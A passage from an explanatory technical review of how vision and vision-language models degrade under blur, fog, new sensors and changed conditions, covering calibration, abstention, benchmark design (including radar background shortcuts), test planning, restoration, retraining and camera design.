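The same nine models averaged 88% on MMBench with the pictures and about 41% without them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, they scored 36% with the pictures and 24% without. Random guessing would give 10%, so the models got much of that accuracy from the wording of the questions and general knowledge.

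A model can answer this way even when it has a picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B what some cows were eating. As they blurred the picture, the model kept answering "hay", although the correct answer was "grains", and its explanations moved from what was visible to what cows normally eat. A cow-shaped blur was enough to produce this answer because cows in the model's training data usually eat hay.

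To find out how common this is, they blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects had disappeared. Averaged over the benchmarks, 29% to 48% of a model's answers stayed the same at every step, depending on the model. Few of these were due to chance, since random answers to a yes-or-no question would match the original all seven times in only 1 of 128 cases. On one benchmark about whether objects are present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. Those questions were probably easier on average, and at the milder steps a blurred shape may have been enough to justify an answer. At the strongest blur, the models can't have used either fine detail or outlines.

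Another experiment used pairs of pictures differing in one countable detail, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited copy with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of the 197 ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 pictures it counted correctly, it gave the same number for the edited copy. Zhou and colleagues then trained small programs to read the count from the network's intermediate layers. Such a program assigned the true number a probability above 50% in half of the cases where the model gave the usual number for an edited picture, so the camera and early layers had preserved the detail and the final layers overrode it.

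Relying on context is often sensible. A plate reader that uses the format of number plates makes fewer mistakes, as in the example of the smeared 8. But context can mislead in exceptional cases, and detecting those is often the reason for having a recognition system. If 95% of ostrich pictures show two legs, a program that always answers "two" with 95% confidence is 95% accurate and perfectly calibrated, whatever the image quality. It looks more robust than a program that counts legs, since blur never lowers its score. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaVA-7B lost the least accuracy under the strongest blur, 12 points compared with 23 and 28 for the other two models. But it also had the lowest accuracy on sharp pictures and the most answers that never changed.

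### Separating blur from misleading text

Many systems give the model retrieved text, such as captions or product pages, alongside the picture. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested four models on 2,000 questions with blurred or cropped pictures and with false documents. The headline accuracy under adverse conditions, 41% to 60%, averages all of these, so only the results for individual conditions show the effect of blur. The first two columns below are calculated from the reported changes in accuracy, so they could be off by a percentage point.

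| Model | Sharp picture, no text | Heavy blur, no text | Sharp picture, false text | Heavy blur, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 73% | 44% | 54% | 97% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 74% | 50% | 44% | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 75% | 47% | 32% | 95% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 68% | 44% | 24% | 95% |

Heavy blur alone lowered scores by 24 to 29 points. A false document alone lowered them by 19 to 44 points, more than blur did for every model except InternVL3. The last column shows the models using the text in place of the picture, so an engineer who saw only those figures would conclude that heavy blur was harmless.

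Without documents, accuracy fell gradually under moderate blur and steeply under heavy blur or when only a small part of the object was visible. The ECE under adverse conditions was 16 to 30 points, but this figure, too, covers both damaged pictures and false text, so the effect of blur or cropping alone on these models' calibration is unknown.

### Recalibrating the confidence

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds value by a constant T that an engineer fits on labelled data. In the example with doubled noise, T = 4 corrects every confidence exactly. The scaling doesn't change the model's answers, so its accuracy stays the same. But when the noise returns to normal, the same T makes the model underconfident. Its confidence is 62% for a reading that warrants 88%.

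No value of T corrects the camera that adds 1 to every reading. For a reading of 1.5, the model gives B a 73% probability when the true probability is 27%. Dividing the log-odds by T can move 73% closer to 50% but never below it. Temperature scaling therefore depends on the assumptions that the shift multiplies all log-odds by the same factor and that the labelled data come from the conditions of use.

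Ferdous tested what happens when the second assumption fails. The model was slightly underconfident on clean pictures, so the fitted T was 0.5, which raises confidence. This reduced the ECE on clean pictures from 9 points to 0.2, but increased it in severe low light from 65 to 76. The increase is expected because dividing the log-odds by 0.5 doubles them, which raises a confidence of 87% to about 98% while accuracy stays at 22%.

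### Leaving doubtful answers out

A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy before and after conditions change. In the example, a threshold of 90% lets the model answer 48% of readings under training conditions, with 96% accuracy. When the noise doubles, the model abstains less often even though it is less accurate, answering 63% of readings with 77% accuracy.

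Real models can do better. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous set a threshold on each model's internal confidence so that the model answered 90% of clean pictures, then used the same threshold for damaged ones.

| Model (both 4-bit) | Pictures | Answered | Accuracy of those answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
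| Qwen2-VL-2B | Severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

The larger model answered fewer questions when the pictures were poor, as it should. But each condition had only 100 pictures, and 39 correct answers out of 39 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

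Offering "cannot tell" as an answer worked well for four of the five models in fog, even where their confidence stayed high, but the results depended on the wording. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" 85% of the time but "I don't know" only 53% of the time. SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording for 96% of clear pictures, so that option was useless for this model.

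The form of the question mattered even more. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a bus, the four confident models answered "cannot tell" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. In the densest fog they answered "no" to almost everything, with internal confidence of at least 92%. A pedestrian warning system has to answer this kind of question, and a wrong "no" is dangerous because it means missing a pedestrian.

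### Checking the input instead of the answer

Another approach ignores the model's confidence and flags inputs that look unlike the training data, on the assumption that the model gets those inputs wrong. In the example, a detector might flag readings below −2 or above 4, which make up 2% of readings in training. When the noise doubles, it flags 18%, which clearly shows that conditions have changed. But the flags are a poor guide to individual errors. The model gets 87% of the flagged readings right, because they lie far from the threshold between the characters. If the system discards them, its accuracy on the rest is 65%, compared with 69% when they are included. Most mistakes occur at readings near 1, which look like the training data.

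A detector that compares embeddings can also raise false alarms. Ramos and colleagues found that image encoders retain traces of the camera, so the detector may react to a new camera even when it does not harm recognition.

Measuring image quality directly avoids some of this. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, added known amounts of blur and noise to labelled pictures, ran object detectors on them and recorded the average precision at each level. On the vehicle, a program estimates blur and noise in small patches of each new picture and looks up the expected precision. Degradation detection in cars, including Tesla's, has a similar purpose.

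The lookup is valid only if the new scenes resemble those used to produce the curves and if blur and noise are the only faults. A colour shift like the one that turned yellow plates orange would change neither measurement. Heavy noise also distorted the blur estimate, so Wischow and colleagues had to add a correction. For vision-language models, Ferdous, and separately Fauzan and Surya, suggest checking the picture before the model receives it, but neither study tested this. Such a check would suit dense fog and darkness, where the fault is easy to measure and the model's confidence is least useful.

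### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators usually have plenty of pictures from the new conditions but no correct answers for them. If the model were still well calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so operators could estimate accuracy without those answers. In the example with doubled noise, this estimate is 88%, but the true accuracy is 69%.

A variation on using average confidence to estimate accuracy does not require full calibration. It uses labelled data from the training conditions to find a confidence level such that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new answers above that level is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. In the example, 84% of answers are right under training conditions, and 84% have a confidence above 66%. The method assumes that these two shares stay equal when conditions change. With doubled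 noise, 88% of answers have a confidence above 66%, so the estimate is as wrong as the average confidence. Both methods fail because the noise moves readings away from the decision threshold without making the answers more accurate.

Comparing two models' answers can also reveal errors. When the models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. This holds under any shift. Estimating accuracy from agreement also requires assuming that the models make largely separate mistakes, which is often false when they use the same sensor data. Suppose two models for the 8 and the B have learned thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2. When the noise doubles from its training level, their agreement rises from 90% to 93% of readings, while the accuracy of each falls from 84% to 69%. Their disagreement then shows only that the average error is at least 3.5%, when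 it is actually 31%. In the densest fog, the vision-language models that answered "no" to nearly every question would have agreed almost completely while being right half the time.

A more elaborate method takes many pairs of models and measures how often the models in each pair agree on old and new data. It assumes that accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data follow the same linear relationship as agreement on the two. That may be reasonable when models lose accuracy by different amounts, but it fails if a bad sensor leads them all to the same wrong answer.

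Comparing two runs of one model has similar limits. Basavaraj and Chandel had each model answer with and without the retrieved text and abstain if the answers differed. With sharp pictures and false text, this raised accuracy from 24–54% to 66–82%, though the models then answered only 35–62% of the questions. With heavily blurred pictures and correct text, the check discarded about half of the questions and did not improve accuracy. The check could detect that the picture and the text conflicted but could not identify which was wrong.

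A small labelled sample can settle such doubts. In the example with doubled noise, an accuracy estimate from 100 labelled readings would usually fall within 9 points of the true 69%, which is close enough to rule out the 88% that both confidence methods give.

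## How should accuracy be tested for conditions that may change?

A test on labelled pictures is the surest way to measure a model's accuracy, but the result depends on how often each condition occurs among the pictures. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow. If 5% of the test pictures show snow, its accuracy on the test is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30% = 94.6%

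At a site where 60% of the pictures show snow, its accuracy is

0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 30% = 57.2%

The model is no worse in snow than it was during the test. It just meets snow more often.

The same effect can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. A competing model might be right 93% of the time in clear weather and 80% in snow. It would score 92.4% on the test, 2 points below the first model, but 85.2% at the snowy site, 28 points above the first. The second model is the better choice wherever snow appears in more than about 9% of pictures.

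If the developer reports accuracy separately for each condition, an operator can calculate overall accuracy for any mix of weather. This assumes that "snow" means the same at the test site and the operator's site, so it helps to record visibility in metres or the light level as well.

An average over many kinds of image damage can mislead in the same way. In tests by Saxena and colleagues of the vision-language model InternVL3.5-4B, mild versions of 27 of the 42 kinds of damage lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most one point, but the most harmful mild version lowered it by 10.8 points.

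### How many trials each condition needs

Splitting the results by condition leaves fewer pictures for each figure. If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

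| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test set of 1,000 pictures with 5% snow has only 50 snow pictures. Even if a model gets all 50 right, its true failure rate in snow could be as high as nearly 6%. If it gets 15 right, its true accuracy in snow could be from about 19% to 44%.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly requires a large number of pictures. Three cameras, four kinds of weather, three distances and two light levels make 72 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 21,600 pictures.

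The trials must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one car in one snowstorm are closer to a single trial than to 300. Similarly, Shaya (2026) warns in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that two radar pictures of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so splitting a collection at random puts near-copies in both the training and the test data. A test report should therefore give the number of different objects, days and sites as well as the number of pictures.

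### High scores on a radar benchmark

Models for radar recognition scored highly on a test for decades without the scores establishing what the models had learned. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture by combining the echoes that an antenna receives as it moves. In the 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released MSTAR, a collection of SAR pictures of ten types of military vehicle, with a resolution of about 0.3 metres. It became the field's main benchmark.

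Under MSTAR's standard operating conditions, a model trains on pictures taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and is tested on pictures taken at 15°. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as to the angle or the version of the vehicle. Some researchers also add noise, blank out part of the vehicle or coarsen the resolution. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explained that methods based on measured examples work only in situations that those examples represent. The MSTAR programme therefore set out to develop methods that predict how a vehicle would look in a new situation.

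Most later researchers trained on the measured pictures anyway. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, averaged their published results:

| Test | Average accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one version of each of ten vehicles | 99.1% | 10% |
| Standard, several versions of two of the ten vehicles | 96.5% | 10% |
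| Extended, three vehicles at 30° | 98.15% | 33% |
| Extended, three vehicles at 45° | 76.32% | 33% |

The drop in accuracy at 45° is more serious than it looks, because the tests at steeper angles include only three vehicles and guessing would be right about a third of the time. Individual methods scored between 36% and 92% at 45°, so the worst was barely better than guessing. The results at 30° gave little indication that accuracy would fall this far.

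Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, which makes published scores hard to compare. Developers could also tune their methods to the test pictures, because they had access to them.

A more basic problem was that the training and test pictures shared background around the vehicles. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using it. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017), Belloni, Balleri and colleagues noted that some methods had performed well even with the vehicles hidden. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues traced part of the effect to how bright the vehicle is relative to its background, which is similar in the training and test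 pictures. A network that learns the background therefore loses little accuracy under standard conditions.

Shaya measured the effect with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, by blacking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 picture, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. When trained and tested on these frames, the network still identified the blacked-out vehicle 73.3% of the time.

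### A newer benchmark with more varied conditions

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection meant to replace MSTAR. The new collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and with two radar bands. In its scene-change test, networks train on vehicles on open ground and are tested on vehicles in a city, a factory site and woodland.

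Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input and repeated each experiment three times:

| What the network received | MSTAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The results for background alone show that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. The evidence for that comes from the new scenes, where networks that had never received the background did 8 points better than those that had. In a 2021 study that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the pictures given to an already trained MSTAR network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Some of that drop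 may have come from the unfamiliar black areas.

The vehicle-only results also show that the radar had recorded enough information to identify the vehicles. The failure in new scenes is therefore at least partly due to a mismatch with the training data, although buildings and trees can also hide a vehicle.

A benchmark score cannot show how much a network depends on the background. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched ConvNeXt's 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR. When given only the background, however, it scored 79.2%, about 6 points higher than ConvNeXt.

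The benchmark by Liu and colleagues changes one condition at a time. The table gives the highest accuracy that any of their ten networks reached.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard conditions) | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarization (direction in which the radio waves vibrate) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to steeper angles | 43.1% |
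| Scene, from open to cluttered ground | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0% |

Changing the radar settings reduced accuracy much less than changing the viewpoint or the scene. The networks had fewer training pictures in the tests with a change than in the standard test, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy. It can't explain why the losses differed between the polarization and depression angle tests, because those two used similar numbers of training pictures. The standard test may also overstate accuracy, since its test pictures are a random 30% of the collection and may include near-copies of training pictures.

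Shaya then examined the depression angle more closely, using 230 training pictures per vehicle in every experiment. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Covering more angles with the same number of pictures did not help. For vehicles seen at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy, and training at both 30° and 60° gave 71.3%.

Adding training pictures at a new angle for only some vehicle types lowered accuracy on the rest. Networks trained only at 15° identified 22.4% of vehicles at 60°. When 30 of the 40 types also had training pictures at 60°, accuracy was 68.6% on those 30 types but fell to 9.0% on the other ten. The networks mistook almost 90% of the pictures of those ten types for one of the 30. With equal numbers of each type, overall accuracy would rise from 22% to about 54%, and anyone who checked only that figure would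 miss the drop on the ten types.

### Four ways to create test conditions

Testers can damage pictures digitally, simulate them, photograph prints or screens, or take the system into the field.

| Kind of test | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally damaged pictures | Changes one thing by a known amount | Effects that arise during capture, before the picture is processed |
| Simulation | Covers rare or dangerous situations | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
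| Recaptured prints or screens | Uses a real lens, sensor and processor on known content | Depth, real distances and weather |
| Field trials | Includes all the effects together | Conditions that did not occur during the trial |

Digital damage is the cheapest option, but success on it is weak evidence about real changes, as the comparison by Taori and colleagues showed.

Simulations can misrepresent the condition they are meant to test. Many radar researchers imitate a partly hidden vehicle by setting some pixels to zero, but Liu and colleagues found that real obstructions look different. A building's radar shadow weakens the vehicle's echoes, and nearby trees can add their own. Simulated radar images also differ from measured ones in their background and the grainy noise typical of radar.

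Recapture, or photographing images shown on a screen or in print, does not require a simulated sensor. ImageNet-ES used it to compare camera settings on the same images. However, a screen or flat print does not reproduce how a solid object looks through fog.

Field trials are the most realistic tests but also the slowest. Eight people spent six months collecting the pictures for ATRNet-STAR, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked on them for about four months. Even so, most flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. The vehicles stood apart from one another, so the collection can't show how well a network would recognise vehicles in a full car park.

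Because the tests have different weaknesses, they work best in sequence. Testers can first use digital damage and simulation to find conditions likely to cause trouble, then use recapture to check the actual camera, and finally run a smaller field trial focused on the worst cases. If the field and simulation results disagree, the field results should count for more.

### Varying the sensor, object and environment

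A test plan starts from a baseline, such as the current camera, familiar vehicles and clear weather. The tester then changes the sensor, the objects and the environment one at a time. This shows the effect of each if everything else, including the amount of training data, stays the same.

Separate tests can miss faults that appear only in combination. Suppose that a model's accuracy is 98% at baseline, 95% with a new camera and 90% in snow. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy with the new camera in snow would be 87%. But the new camera might set its exposure by the bright snow and leave the vehicles too dark, so that accuracy is only 60%. The interaction between the two changes is

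60 − 95 − 90 + 98 = −27 percentage points

The effect of room lighting in the tests by Baek and colleagues depended on the camera's settings in this way.

Testing every combination of conditions is often impractical, but a tester can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer tests. For example, three cameras, three kinds of weather, three distances and three vehicle types make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair once, such as each camera with each kind of weather. This plan could still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present together, so combinations that would be dangerous or common in use are worth testing separately.

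Interpolating between tested conditions is risky. The US Department of Defense warns that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input. In the MSTAR results, for example, average accuracy was almost the same at 30° as at 15°, then fell by more than 20 points at 45°.

Shaya recommends reporting two more results with every accuracy figure, one for the object alone and one for the background alone. Producing them takes only two extra training runs for each set of conditions. A similar check for a number-plate reader would be to cover the plate and see whether the program still gives an answer.

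### Right once or right every time

Most of these tests give a model one attempt at each picture, which can hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

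Single-try accuracy is the share of all these answers that are right. The stricter measure is the probability that a model gets four attempts at each of the four variants right, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question, but only a 33% chance of four correct answers. Multiplying the probabilities for the four variants gives the result for the group.

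The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. Small gaps between models also became large on the stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure, only 61% of groups would pass. The top models did better because their failures were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could therefore remove only part of this shortfall.

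Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture, so the models did worse on questions with pictures. The most common of these errors were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the stricter measure fell only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision tasks, but from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and procedural tasks.

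At least three out of four people solved the original question in every group, so missing information probably doesn't explain most of the visual errors. Another AI model classified the errors, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. The 73% does not describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models had got wrong. Most of the pictures were also computer-generated, so the exam doesn't test how models respond to a different camera. To use the same measure in the field, testers could photograph each scene several times, with small changes in position, and count how often all the answers for a scene are right.

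### What official rules require when the sensor changes

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of military systems that use AI. Each test strategy must include performance measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system evolves, for example through "new sensors". The strategy must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Before the system enters service, the programme manager must set out what will trigger new tests.

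A new sensor therefore needs a new evaluation under the manual, though not necessarily a repeat of every test. The manual doesn't set a minimum number of trials or an acceptable loss of accuracy, so each programme decides both. It also excludes generative AI, including vision-language models that write their answers.

Some of the manual's other rules address weaknesses of MSTAR. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never receive and that shares no examples with the training data. This rule alone would not have exposed the background problem, because MSTAR's training and test sets also have no pictures in common. The manual also requires the independent set to include examples unlike the training data, to show how well the system works when conditions change. Testers may supplement live tests with simulation, but they must first check that it accurately represents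 the system and its surroundings.

A retest after a change of camera can be fairly small if the tester photographs the same scenes with both cameras. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 scenes with the old camera and 870 with the new one. If the two cameras photographed separate sets of scenes, the 3-point loss would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If they photographed the same scenes, only those the model gets right with one camera and wrong with the other affect the comparison. If 40 scenes change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin is about 1.4 points. Separate sets would need about four times as many pictures for the same precision.

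## Can processing, retraining or camera control recover lost accuracy?

When a model loses accuracy, an engineer can process the pictures, retrain the model or change what the camera records. Only changing what the camera records can lower the Bayes error, because by the data-processing inequality, sharpening and denoising cannot add information about the scene. They still make some models more accurate by reducing the rest of the error, which consists of mismatch loss and the model's own shortfall.

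The camera that adds 1 to every reading causes a mismatch. Subtracting 1 lowers the error from 26.1% to 15.9%, just as retraining would, although the corrected readings contain no more information than before. If the noise doubles instead, processing cannot help. A denoiser would move each reading towards the more likely average, 0 or 2, but each reading would stay on the same side of 1, so the model would make the same mistakes.

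Processing can also help when the training and test pictures come from the same camera. Turgeman and Tirer prove this for any finite number of training pictures, using a classifier that learns the average picture of each class. Their processing step replaces a picture's values with fewer combinations of them that keep the whole difference between the two classes. In the earlier example with 2,000 values and 100 training pictures per class, their formula gives an error of 38%. Reducing each picture to 200 values lowers the error to 24%, as much as ten times the training data would. Reducing it to 20 values lowers the error to about 17%, close to the Bayes error, which is 15.9% in all three cases. The classifier improves because it has fewer averages to estimate from the same pictures. An engineer can learn the right combinations from unlabelled pictures, so the benefit comes from extra data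 about the classes rather than new information in the picture under test.

### Denoising for people and for networks

Standard denoisers are designed to make pictures look good, and they may remove information that a network could use. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) tested this by measuring the noise and blur of a phone camera and adding them to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The Inception-v4 network classified 80.2% of the original photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy in very dim light.

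| Method | 3 lux | 6 lux | 6 lux with blur from the edge of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.5% | 63.6% | 37.7% |
| Original network after standard clean-up | 47.4% | 67.0% | 36.2% |
| Network retrained on damaged pictures | 64.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Denoiser and network trained together | 69.6% | 74.8% | 66.0% |

For the first two columns, the second row shows results from the better of two standard denoisers. The other denoiser lowered accuracy at 3 lux to 32.2%. Retraining helped far more than either denoiser, so much of the original loss came from a mismatch between the training and test images.

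Training the denoiser together with the network gave the best results. The denoiser's images were noisier than those from standard denoisers and less similar to the originals by the usual measure, but kept more fine detail. At 3 lux, this combination scored 5 points higher than the retrained network with the same input data, so the retrained network's lower score was not due to information missing from the input. The combination also had extra layers and took five days to train instead of one, which may account for some of the gain.

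Diamond and colleagues trained a separate system for each light level and blur, and each system works only if the operator knows both in advance. Their simulation also left out the camera's colour filters, which they expected to worsen the effects of noise and blur.

### When restoration helps

Restoration software tries to undo blur, noise or darkness, usually after training on pairs of clean and damaged pictures. It can help most when the recognition model has never trained on damaged pictures. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) tested a restoration method for pictures taken from above, using an object detector that was trained only on clean pictures and then left unchanged. Restoration recovered 76% of the average precision that the detector lost to simulated damage, so the damaged pictures must still have contained enough information for that recovery. It also improved detection on real damaged pictures.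 The test does not show whether retraining the detector would have recovered more.

Super-resolution, which enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail, can make detection worse. In *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection*, Luncanu and Spînu (2026) shrank photographs to a quarter of their width and height, enlarged them again and ran the detector YOLOv8 on the results. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found. Simple interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from its neighbours, scored 0.529. Networks trained to recreate the original photographs produced images measurably closer to the originals but scored only 0.517 to 0.521.

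Luncanu and Spînu then trained a network to preserve what the detector needs and applied only 15% of its correction. For small objects, this raised the F1 score from 0.427 to 0.436. The original photographs scored 0.479, so the correction recovered about a sixth of the loss. They tried four strengths of correction, and the final score is identical to the best of the four, so they may have chosen the strength using the test pictures. If they did, the result may overestimate the recovery.

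Restoration and retraining partly do the same job, so using both helps less than the sum of their separate benefits. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied face recognition in long-range video, where moving air blurs and warps the picture. The table shows how often the right person was among a network's 20 best matches.

| Training pictures | Without restoration | With restoration |
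|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face photographs | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| The same, plus low-quality long-range pictures | 73.9% | 74.5% |

Adding the low-quality pictures to the training data raised the score by 8.8 points. Restoration added 2.1 points before they were included and only 0.6 after. The smaller gain is consistent with restoration helping mainly by making poor pictures look like the training data.

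With another face-recognition model, already trained on long-range footage, restoring every video lowered the average of three accuracy measures by 0.07 points. Guo and colleagues point out that restoration relies on what faces usually look like, so it can replace a person's distinctive features with typical ones. They trained a second program to predict which videos restoration would help. It left about 70% of the videos unrestored, and the average rose to 0.57 points above the result without restoration. Training the restorer together with the recognition model increased this gain to 1 point. But when they trained the restorer for recognition alone, its pictures became very poor and more people went unidentified.

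### What retraining cannot recover

Retraining on degraded images cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. It also often recovers only part of the accuracy lost when test conditions differ from training conditions, as with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES, because the new training images rarely cover every condition.

Retraining is also less effective when one model has to serve several cameras. Suppose half of the readings come from the original camera and half from the one that adds 1, and the model's input doesn't include which camera took each reading.

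| Model | Error on the mixture |
|---|---|
| Old threshold of 1 | 21.0% |
| Retrained on the mixture, threshold of 1.5 | 18.8% |
| Retrained, with a separate threshold for each camera | 15.9% |

Retraining on the mixture lowers the error by 2.2 points, and recording which camera took each picture lowers it by another 2.9. A network may be able to identify the camera from traces in the picture, like those Ramos and colleagues found, but a label is more reliable and takes almost no effort to record.

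### Designing the camera for the model

A different camera can record information that the old one lost. Some researchers therefore simulate the camera and train its settings together with the recognition model. Khan and Gauch did this for segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They scored each camera by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the true region overlap by the total area that the two cover, and the score is the average over all classes. These are the results for street scenes from the KITTI-360 collection:

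| Simulated camera | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard Bayer colour filters, no lens blur | 0.604 |
| Learned colour filters, no lens blur | 0.623 |
| Learned colour filters and learned lens blur | 0.603 |
| None (clean pictures sent straight to the network) | 0.640 |

The learned filters recovered about half the gap between the standard camera and the clean pictures, but adding a learned lens removed the gain. On a second collection, with fog, night, rain and snow, the learned filters raised the score from 0.665 to 0.685. Khan and Gauch changed their sensor simulation between those two runs, so they treat that comparison as only a rough guide.

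It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the filters. The learned pattern was almost the same as the Bayer pattern, and Khan and Gauch attribute the gain to small adjustments of the colour mixtures and to training the whole system together. Better training might therefore achieve some of the gain with an ordinary camera. The simulation also began with finished colour pictures, so the filters could only remix three existing colour channels. Larger patterns, with nine or sixteen filters instead of four, lowered the scores to 0.617 and 0.613 because they added no new colours and each filter covered a smaller share of the pixels. Real filters that admit other wavelengths could behave differently.

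### Can blur ever help?

Khan and Gauch argue that no lens blur can help segmentation. They model the scene and the noise as Gaussian and write the information that a measurement y carries about a scene x as

I(y; x) = ½ ∫ log(1 + |p̂(ω)|² Sₓ(ω)/Sₙ(ω)) dω

where Sₓ and Sₙ are the strengths of the scene and the noise at stripe frequency ω. Because blur can only lower |p̂|, the information is greatest with no blur at all.

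This formula measures information about the whole scene, and a lens could in principle discard much of the scene but keep what matters for the label. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout*, close this gap with a proof about the label itself. Let A be the blur, X the scene and ε the noise, which has the same strength in every pixel. They split the noise into two independent parts, ε = Aη + ζ, where η is as strong as the original noise. The blurred camera's picture is then

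AX + ε = A(X + η) + ζ

A camera without blur would record X + η. Software could turn that picture into the blurred camera's picture by blurring it and adding some noise, so the data-processing inequality applies. This is always possible because blur never amplifies a pattern, including the noise.

Similar reasoning works for photon noise, although it is not additive Gaussian noise. A blurred lens moves each photon at random to a nearby pixel, and software could move the recorded photons in the same way afterwards. The argument fails when pixels saturate. If two lamps of different brightness both push a pixel to its maximum value, they look equally bright in a sharp picture. Blur spreads their light over many pixels that stay below the maximum, so it can preserve the difference.

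The argument also assumes that the detector records every fine detail of the light that reaches it. With few or widely spaced pixels, aliasing adds false stripes that software cannot remove afterwards. Suppose readings average 0 for one class and 2 for the other, and false stripes shift each reading randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5. A lens that blurs the image slightly might make the classes easier to tell apart by removing 90% of the stripes and only 10% of the difference between the classes.

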